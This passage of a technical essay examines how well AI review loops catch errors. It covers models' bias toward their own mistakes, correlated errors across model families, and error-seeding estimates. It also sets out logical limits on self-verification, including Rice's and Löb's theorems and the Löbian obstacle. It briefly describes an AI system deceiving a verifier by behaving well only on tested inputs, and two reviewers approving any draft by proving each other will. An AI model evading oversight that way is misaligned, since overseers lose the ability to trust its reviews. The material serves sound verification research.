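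*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a simpler limit. Let P(s) be what an agent perceives of an input s. Any verdict the agent computes is a function of P(s), so if P(s) = P(s′), the two inputs get the same verdict. For example, Claude Code has a judge that reads the conversation but cannot open files. If two runs produce the same conversation, but the files are correct in only one, the judge cannot approve one run and reject the other. A second judge helps only if it distinguishes inputs that the first does not, for example by reading the files.

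The result assumes that the agent keeps no memory between inputs. The random seed counts as part of the input, so a model that samples its verdicts may pass a text once and reject it the next time. Repeating the review still can't distinguish two texts that look the same to the model under every seed, because both have the same chance of passing.

This limit is strict when the reviewer lacks access to something, but weak when it has the whole output. As Mahran points out, a system that can copy its input word for word distinguishes that input from every other. A language model can copy both versions of the bubble sort from the first section, so it distinguishes "greater than" from "greater than or equal to". If it passes the faulty version, it did not work out how that difference changes the sort's behavior on [2, 2]. The lemma doesn't cover such failures, and only experiments can show how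 often an author and a reviewer share them.

### Do models overlook their own errors?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged proposed answers in a new conversation that left out the reasoning behind them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

A high acceptance rate could mean that the models are lenient. To separate leniency from self-preference, the researchers collected wrong answers from all six models and had each model judge them without telling it which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each author model's errors were. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those odds, a model that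 accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of the cases where that answer was wrong. In a five-turn review loop, at least two thirds of the initially wrong answers on every dataset ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 6% were corrected. These models are much more lenient on medical images than on everyday ones, so the rates are weak evidence about strong models reviewing text. The comparison between authors is still good evidence that a fresh context alone does not remove self-preference.

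The way a prompt presents an answer also affects whether a model corrects its errors. Brilliant cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models corrected errors presented as outside input but, on average, failed to correct 64.5% of the same errors in their own output. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an older study in which six models' bias towards their own output grew with each round of self-correction.

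Difficult text is hard to review carefully, even without self-preference. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, written by leading models of the time. The researchers then tested 29 reviewers on the same steps. They report two averages of each reviewer's accuracy on right and wrong steps, from which the two accuracies can be calculated. GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 approved about 94% and caught about 79%, assuming it also erred towards approval. The researchers found that weak reviewers did badly mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

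A reviewer from another company can also miss many errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review answers to grade-school mathematics problems by Qwen models of different sizes. It missed 12% of the smallest model's errors and 55% of the errors made by a model 28 times as large. The reviewer stayed the same, so the difference is probably due to stronger models making subtler errors, as Iyengar's results for unit tests also suggest.

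On harder problems, replacing the GPT-4o-mini reviewer with the stronger GPT-4.1 cut the share of missed errors from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. The error rate estimated from the reviewer's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate was between 14% and 32%. A loop's internal statistics cannot reveal a reviewer's blind spot if they all depend on that reviewer.

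### How independent are different models?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them can't be expected to reach the 1% in the first calculation, which assumes unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies.

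Some of this agreement has innocent causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose listed answer is B but which every tested model answered with D. Agreement on a tempting wrong option still matters, though, because a second reviewer needs to resist that kind of error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k votes each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

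n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

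These figures probably exaggerate the problem for tasks with clear answers. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed strongly on a third of the items. The effective number of votes also describes what happens when reviewers' verdicts are averaged. If a loop instead rejects an answer when any reviewer objects, its ability to catch errors depends on how often all the reviewers miss the same error.

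### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Multi-version programming runs several separately written versions of a program and uses the majority answer. Engineers expected it to be very reliable because they assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write the same anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it, and ran every version on a million random inputs.

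Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students objected that the student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that their own study had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than the critics' own, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics' study had not tested for independence. They added that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting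 identical faults understates how often programs fail together. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with other programs. The reply is convincing on independence, but it leaves open whether a stricter process would produce fewer joint failures, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, groups of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about one seventeenth of the rate for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, because a majority of three fails when at least two versions fail, and there are three possible pairs. The actual rate was about 27 times as high.

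*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent failures the average would have been below one. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a new author or reviewer would find just as difficult.

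Using several models is therefore reasonable as long as nobody multiplies their error rates together. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires.

### A new context, a new prompt or another model

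The easiest change is to review the answer in a fresh context. The reviewer then can't be persuaded by the author's reasoning, because it doesn't see it, but the model still has the same knowledge and habits. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their system for writing proofs for open mathematical problems. In their earliest attempts, one model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls. It often missed subtle flaws in its own work, so they moved to a more independent verification stage that can use several models.

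Their later results complicate that account. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. It accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts confirmed all 17. By the rule for clean samples in the previous section, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 16%, or more if several of the proofs concern the same problem. The result still shows that a model can review its own work well. By then the reviewer compared the problem statement word by word with the original, checked the citations, and then went through the argument step by step, instead of giving a single overall verdict. An and colleagues don't separate the effect of these checks from that of a newer model.

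Using a different model as the reviewer reduces shared errors more than giving the same model a new prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they came from different families. By Kohli's formula, two judges are therefore equivalent to 1.3 independent votes in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed every individual judge.

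Changing the family also reduces favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested preferred answers from their own. But the second reviewer has to be strong enough for the task, as Rajput and colleagues' results show, and its overall error rate is a poor guide to how much it adds. Suppose that reviewer A misses 40% of errors and that two candidates are available to review what A passes (the figures are invented):

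| Second reviewer | Errors it catches overall | Errors it catches among those A misses | Errors that survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 65% | 20% | 32% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 24% |

C is the better reviewer to pair with A, even though B is better on its own. Choosing between them requires testing each on errors that A has missed.

### Narrow questions about one step or one error

The other way to get more from a reviewer is to give it an easier question. Checking whether one specific objection to a ten-page proof is justified takes much less work than deciding whether the proof is valid, which requires searching the whole text for errors.

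Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify on this difference. It reviews a solution as follows:

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits the parts again, until they are too small to divide usefully or reach a set depth.
2. For each part, and for the solution as a whole, a proposer lists possible errors. It has the full solution available but concentrates on that part.
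3. A validator considers one proposed error at a time and decides, in repeated votes, whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" votes for any one error reaches a threshold.

The proposer can afford false alarms because the validator removes most of them. With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, Nie and colleagues compared this with repeated votes on the whole solution. They set the thresholds so that each method rejected at most 5% of valid solutions:

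| Invalid solutions rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the whole solution | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| Propose and validate | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| Propose and validate, with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. Adding more votes on the whole solution helped only at first, as the blind-spot formula predicts. Propose-and-validate did better with the same model and the same amount of computation, so part of what looks like a blind spot must come from how broad the question is. Propose-and-validate still passed about 40% of the invalid research proofs. A user would also have to set its threshold from labelled examples, like the cutoffs in the previous section.

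*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places in the proof. This is a single case, and the author who chose it helped develop OSVerify, but it shows that a long series of clean reviews can be weak evidence that a proof is correct, even when the reviewers are models from two companies.

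In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) has the reviewer write out every step of a proof in more detail instead of looking for errors. For each step, the reviewer lists which facts come from the proof itself, which come from the literature, and which are trivial. Each fact from the literature needs a precise citation or its own proof. The reviewer accepts the proof only if it can complete every step. If it thinks it has found an error, it must state the error explicitly and re-examine it before rejecting the proof.

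Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. The method rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. An ordinary review of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking form. The method exposed these by requiring citations. With only 10 invalid proofs in the test, rejecting all of them is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The three wrong rejections came from unstated conventions. In one, the proof relied on a property that specialists take for granted, but the reviewer did not assume it.

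Narrow questions also help with images. Jin and colleagues had a model identify which visible detail would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail in a fresh context with both answers hidden. Their full method reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

On this evidence, a designer who can make only one change should probably break the review into narrow questions rather than add reviewers. The two changes also work well together, because a model from another family can propose the errors or validate them. If a program can answer a narrow question, it should be used instead of a model. A later section covers such checks.

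### Estimating what survives with planted errors

Anyone who has chosen reviewers still needs to know how many errors get past all of them. One method, called error seeding in software engineering, is to plant known errors in correct outputs and count how many the reviewers find.

Suppose that a tester plants 200 errors, one per output. The first review catches 120 of them, and a second review of the remaining 80 catches 30 more. The shares that survive are then s₁ = 80/200 = 0.40 and s₂ = 50/200 = 0.25. Under the blind-spot formula, 1 − s₁ = (1 − b)(1 − m) and 1 − s₂ = (1 − b)(1 − m²). Dividing the second equation by the first gives

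1 + m = (1 − s₂)/(1 − s₁) = 0.75/0.60 = 1.25,

so m = 0.25, and b = 1 − 0.60/0.75 = 0.20. Of the 50 errors left, about 40 are in the blind spot, and the reviewer happened to miss the other 10 twice. A third review should therefore catch 7 or 8 of them, which gives the tester a way to check the estimate. Real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. If they vary gradually in difficulty, this calculation overstates the share that the reviewer would never find, apart from sampling error, so it errs on the side of caution.

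Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain in a body of work. If the reviewers find 80% of the planted errors and 40 natural ones, the natural total is about 40/0.80 = 50, so about 10 remain.

That estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder to find. The author failed to notice its natural errors while writing, so they are concentrated in its blind spots. A model asked to plant an error typically writes something it can recognise as wrong, and a reviewer of the same family will probably recognise it too. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors in Hard2Verify because they may not represent the errors models make naturally. If the reviewers in the example find 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the tester will calculate that about 4 natural errors remain when the true number is about 27.

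Planted errors are therefore best for showing that a reviewer is inadequate. A reviewer that misses many of them will probably miss natural errors too, but a good score doesn't show that it finds natural ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses deliberately corrupted facts in this way to find out when judges on a panel miss the same errors. It checks the panel's approvals against sources when the risk of such a joint miss is high.

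A better test set for estimating which errors survive review consists of mistakes that the current author really made and that tests, users or experts later exposed. The tester keeps each wrong output exactly as the author wrote it, as Jin and colleagues did, and mixes in correct outputs so that a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting everything. This set still omits errors that nobody has discovered, which are the most likely to be of a kind that the author, the reviewers and the testers all tend to miss.

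## Whether the loop can prove its own reviewer sound

No number of tests can show that a reviewer never misses an error, but a proof might. If a loop could prove that its reviewer passes only correct outputs, it would have the sound checker that partial correctness requires, and nobody would have to estimate error rates from labelled examples. Several theorems of mathematical logic limit such proofs, though they rule out less than people often think.

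### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has the property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties such as "sorts every list correctly", but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which describes a program's text.

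The proof reduces the question to the halting problem. Suppose a procedure R could decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. To find out whether some program M halts on input w, one would write

```
f(x):
    run M on w and ignore the result
    return sort(x)
```

where sort is a function already known to be correct. If M halts on w, then f sorts every list. If M runs forever, f never returns anything. R's verdict on f would therefore settle whether M halts on w, and no procedure can do that for every M and w.

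Like Turing's result about halting, the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and sound checkers that sometimes answer "unknown".

A review loop also has an advantage because its author chooses which program to submit. The author can write the sorting function in a form that is easy to prove correct, such as the quicksort with a three-way split, and the checker can reject any program it can't verify. Some programming languages work this way, accepting only programs whose repetitions visibly end.

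A particular set of axioms can still be too weak to provide a proof. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) discusses an extremely fast-growing function whose computation stops on every input. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the computation stops on any given number, but can't prove the single statement that it stops on all of them. Proofs about ordinary software rarely come near this limit.

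### Does Rice's theorem rule out verifying advanced AI?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers any AI system that can run arbitrary programs and rewrite itself without restriction. Its first result is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. This is correct, and it is essentially Rice's theorem with safety as the property.

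But a developer needs to verify only one system, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Some properties can be proved even for a system that can run any program. For example, suppose an interpreter can run any program, and a final step blanks out every output containing a certain word. It is easy to prove that the combined system never outputs that word, even though nobody can predict in general what the interpreter will compute.

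Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can in principle check a single finite system by exhaustive search, but objects that the search can be impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita also cites a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. These are also limits on general methods. Many individual statements about systems of every size have short proofs, for example that a given function sorts lists of any length.

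The argument about self-modification is more original, but it contains a mistake. Let Φ be the operation that turns each version of a system into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain Φ, no procedure can decide for every program whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged, then concludes that no procedure can decide whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe, and that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behavior has stopped changing.

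Neither conclusion follows, because the proof relies on programs whose current safety is unknown. Both fail in simple cases. In the paper's example, Φ turns every program into one that returns a result on no input except possibly 0. If "safe" means returning a result on every input, then no next version is safe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the next version of every safe program.

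For the other conclusion, let Φ turn a program g into

```
next(y):
    if g(0) = 0: run forever
    return g(y) + 1
```

This Φ satisfies the theorem's conditions. In particular, it turns the safe program that always returns 0 into an unsafe one. But if the first version always returns 1, the next always returns 2, the one after that always returns 3, and so on. The behavior changes at every step, and a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

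Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can deceive any verifier that observes its behavior on finitely many inputs, by behaving well on exactly those inputs. This is a sound warning about testing, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code, because a finite proof about code can cover infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that developers can avoid the impossibility result for self-modification by restricting which changes the system may make, though this makes the system less capable. Few review loops need unrestricted self-modification, so most would lose little capability under such a restriction.

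### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Rice's theorem allows a proof that a particular reviewer is sound, but a loop's own reviewer is harder for the loop to prove sound.

Suppose the reviewer passes an output only if it finds a proof, in some theory T, that the output meets the specification. A theory is a set of axioms and rules of deduction. In this section, T no longer stands for the budget. The reviewer is sound if everything T proves about outputs is true. The question is whether T can prove that the reviewer is sound.

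T can at least express the question, because proofs are strings of symbols, numbers can encode strings, and T can prove statements about numbers. □p means "T proves p", and ⊥ is a plainly false statement such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, written ¬□⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a theory does not prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result about the same theories:

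if T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

The statement □p → p means "if T proves p, then p is true," which is a modest expression of self-trust. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable seems safe, but if T could prove that claim, T would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true.

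*Löb's theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, shows that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where p is ⊥. In that case □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the theory's consistency, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □:

- (a) if T proves q, then T proves □q;
- (b) T proves □(q → r) → (□q → □r);
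- (c) T proves □q → □□q.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then p", or □L → p. Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers guarantees that such a sentence exists. Now assume that T proves □p → p.

1. T proves L → (□L → p), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → p), by (a) and (b).
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □p), by (b) again.
4. T proves □L → □□L, by (c), so with line 3 it proves □L → □p.
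5. With the assumption □p → p, T proves □L → p.
6. But □L → p is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By (a), T proves □L, and with line 5 it proves p.

It follows that a consistent T proves □p → p only for statements p that it also proves. It therefore cannot prove, for every statement p, that if T proves p, then p is true.

This limit applies even to a function that T can prove wrong, such as the faulty bubble sort. Let p be the statement that this function sorts every finite list. T can prove that p is false by following the function's endless swaps on [2, 2]. If T also proved □p → p, it would prove p by Löb's theorem and be inconsistent. So a consistent T cannot prove "if T proves that this function is correct, then it is correct". To do so, T would have to prove that it does not also prove p, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

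A loop that reasons in T therefore cannot prove in T that its own reviewer is sound. Pudlák (2016) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that such a proof would have little value anyway. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so the proof would reassure only someone who already trusted the theory. In Pudlák's view, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of all the other consistent ones.

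### The Löbian obstacle

The limit matters more when a system has to approve a new version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same T.

If the successor is to be any cleverer than its parent, the parent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. It has to argue in general terms:

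1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's design. Line 2 is □p → p for statements the parent has not yet seen, and T cannot prove it in general because of Löb's theorem.

A theory stronger than T can prove T sound. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that T is sound, T₂ be T₁ with the added axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. The fifth successor reasons in T, and the next would have to use a still weaker theory. Extending the series beyond all the finite levels doesn't help, because any descending path still ends after finitely many steps.

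Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the problem. The first is an endless chain of theories, where each trusts the next under a condition that it can verify case by case but not in general. In their example, the agent would have to believe that standard set theory is inconsistent. The second adds an unknown number k to the theory, and each act of trust lowers k by one. The agent never learns how large k is, so it can never be sure that any trust is left. These constructions show that successors don't have to keep getting weaker, but neither is a plausible way for a real agent to reason.

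### Replies to the obstacle

One reply is that an agent can rely on a system without proving it sound. People use arithmetic without first proving it sound, and a chess program follows its rules without containing a theorem that they are the right ones. Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that T is sound, but the agent can still act on its own proofs in T. On this view, an agent that already does so has no reason to treat a successor's proofs differently.

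The objection is that this restates the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent acts only on what it can prove, so its trust in T has to appear somewhere in its design. If the trust is a new axiom, "T is sound", the agent reasons in T₁, which is T plus that axiom, and can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₁. If the axiom is "T, together with this axiom, is sound", the resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If the trust is part of the rule for choosing actions, someone has to specify that rule and show that it leads to good decisions.

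The reply works if the successor hands over each proof before acting on it, because the parent can then check the proof and use it as its own. But the obstacle concerns a successor that acts on proofs its parent will never see, and the reply does not work in that case.

Another reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value.

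The best-developed theory of such reasoning is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them as it finds more proofs. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has a form of self-trust. The probability it gives a statement today, conditional on it giving that statement a probability above 90% on some later day, is at least about 90%. This resembles □p → p, with "will later believe" in place of "proves". The result avoids Löb's theorem because it is only approximate, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

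The guarantee covers only long-run behavior and sets no limit on the error on any particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems. A review loop limited to eight rounds therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

### What a fixed budget changes

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proofs of any length, but a loop with a budget can find only short ones. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. For any fixed n, a consistent T can prove Con(n).

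Con(n) is useful to a reviewer because it rules out short proofs of anything that a short calculation can refute. Suppose T had a short proof that a function returns [1, 2] when given [2, 1], but the function actually returns [2, 1]. Running the function step by step gives a T-proof that it returns [2, 1]. Together, the two proofs make a contradiction that is only somewhat longer. If T has no contradiction of that length, it has no such false proof.

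The simplest way to prove Con(n) is to check every string of up to n symbols and confirm that none proves a contradiction. As Freund and Pakhomov note, the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000.

Much shorter proofs exist. A proof with n symbols can only contain formulas of limited complexity, and T can define truth for such formulas, although not for all formulas at once. T can then show that every line of a short proof is true, so the last line is not a contradiction. Pudlák used this idea to prove that the length of the shortest T-proof of Con(n) is at most polynomial in n for a wide class of theories, including Peano arithmetic and standard set theory.

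The proof can't be extremely short either. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, where ε > 0 depends on T. The argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that means "T has no proof of this sentence with n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so any proof of it in T has more than n symbols. T can derive the sentence from Con(n) in relatively few steps, so Con(n) can't have a very short proof.

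For some theories and proof systems, the bounds are much closer together. The length of the shortest proof grows at most in proportion to n and at least in proportion to n/(log n)². Proving that such a theory T has no contradiction up to length n therefore takes nearly as many symbols as the longest proofs the statement covers.

A fixed limit therefore makes an otherwise impossible proof feasible. Pudlák's objection still applies, however, because an inconsistent T would also prove Con(n). A proof of Con(n) is evidence only if it uses a theory we already trust. A proof by exhaustive search needs only a very weak theory, but it is too long to be practical. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a stronger theory T whose Con(n) has no S-proofs of polynomial length, which would mean there is no general shortcut. Proving this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, which remains an open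 problem.

Freund and Pakhomov found an exception by adding to Peano arithmetic an axiom called slow consistency, a weak form of the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove this axiom, so the new theory is strictly stronger. Yet for every n, Peano arithmetic has a proof, of length polynomial in n, that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. An agent could therefore show that a successor with a slightly stronger theory will not contradict itself in proofs up to a given length. The Löbian obstacle rules this out for proofs of unlimited length.

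### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

All of these proofs are for a value of n that someone has already chosen. A designer might prefer a single proof that covers every budget, and Critch showed that Löb's theorem then returns. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as a budget, and write □ₙ for "T has a proof, with at most n symbols, that". Critch's theorem is:

if T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

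The length limit f(k) has to grow fast enough with k. Critch estimates that for practical proof systems, it only needs to grow faster than every multiple of log k.

To relate this to the previous results, let p(k) be ⊥ for every k. The assumption becomes the claim that T has no contradiction of length f(k) for any k. Since f(k) grows without limit, this is equivalent to the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. T can prove each case separately, such as Con(1,000) or Con(1,000,000), but no single proof in T covers them all.

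Critch's main application is FairBot, a program that plays a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof, of up to k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument at first. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's design, a short proof of p(k) makes p(k) true, so the theorem applies and p(k) follows.

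The same argument applies to two identical reviewers that each pass a draft if they can prove that the other will pass it. With a large enough limit on proof length, both will pass the draft whatever it contains. Their approvals would be logically justified but would give no information about the draft. When reviewers rely on one another's verdicts, at least one verdict needs to depend on the draft itself.

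### Using a proof without trusting the prover

Most review loops can avoid these difficulties because they don't need to trust a prover in general. Suppose the author submits a sorting function along with a complete proof in T that it is correct. A checker confirms that each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. If the proof passes, T proves that the function is correct. The loop never uses □p → p, which is needed only for proofs that nobody has examined. In the theories Pudlák considers, checking time grows only polynomially with the length of the proof.

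It helps to separate two claims about such a checker:

- The checker passes only valid T-proofs.
- Every statement with a valid T-proof is true.

The first is a claim about one program that manipulates strings, and T may well be able to prove it. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's rules this out. The second is the soundness of T, which people have to accept on other grounds, such as the plausibility of its axioms and long experience with them. Few mathematicians seriously doubt the axioms of ordinary arithmetic. Proof assistants, described in the next section, work this way.

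This also lets a self-improving loop avoid the Löbian obstacle. The loop may replace its author, its prompts and its search methods any number of times without proving anything about the replacements, as long as every output must pass the same checker. Only a change to the checker or to T needs separate approval, which a person can give.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about consistent theories in which anything that follows from accepted statements is also accepted. A language model is not such a theory, because it can accept a statement in one call and reject it in the next, or accept two premises and reject their obvious conclusion. The theorems therefore don't prevent a model from outputting the claim that all its reviews are correct. That claim is poor evidence, though, because a model that makes errors in reviewing its outputs may also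 make errors in assessing its own reliability, much as an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

The theorems also do not explain why models make mistakes when they review their own work. The terminal agents missed nearly 40% of their wrong solutions, but a more careful check would have caught many of those errors, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a check.

Rice's theorem applies to the programs a model writes, which may have to handle inputs of any length, but it does not strictly apply to the model as a reviewer. A model with a fixed context window and a limit on its output can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle one could list all its verdicts. This is impossible in practice because even 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. No one knows a feasible way to prove that a large language model reviews correctly on all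 of them, so its error rate has to be measured.

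## Adding a checker that does not depend on the model

A loop can replace a model's review with an external checker, a program whose verdict on each draft doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Many such programs are short enough for people to prove sound.

### Checking one result at a time

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) developed this idea for ordinary programs. They proposed checking a program's result on a given input instead of proving the program correct. With high probability, the checker should pass the result if the program is right on every input, and reject it if the result is wrong. Checking should also take much less time than computing the answer, which rules out using a second copy of the program as the checker.

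For the sorting task, the checker tests the two conditions of the specification every time the function runs:

```
safe_sort(x):
    x₀ ← a copy of x
    y ← sort(x)
    if y is not in order: report failure
    if any value occurs a different number of times in x₀ and y: report failure
    return y
```

Here sort can be any function that a review loop has delivered. If it drops repeated items and returns [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], the counts differ, and the user gets a failure report instead of a wrong list. The copy is necessary because some functions overwrite their input. Without the copy, a function that replaced every item of x with zero and returned x would pass the check.

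Approving the function sort once and for all requires a claim about infinitely many lists, whereas safe_sort requires a claim only about the list it has just received. The drawback is that an error may not be found until someone needs the answer. safe_sort also needs to set a time limit on sort, because the check never runs if sort doesn't return.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

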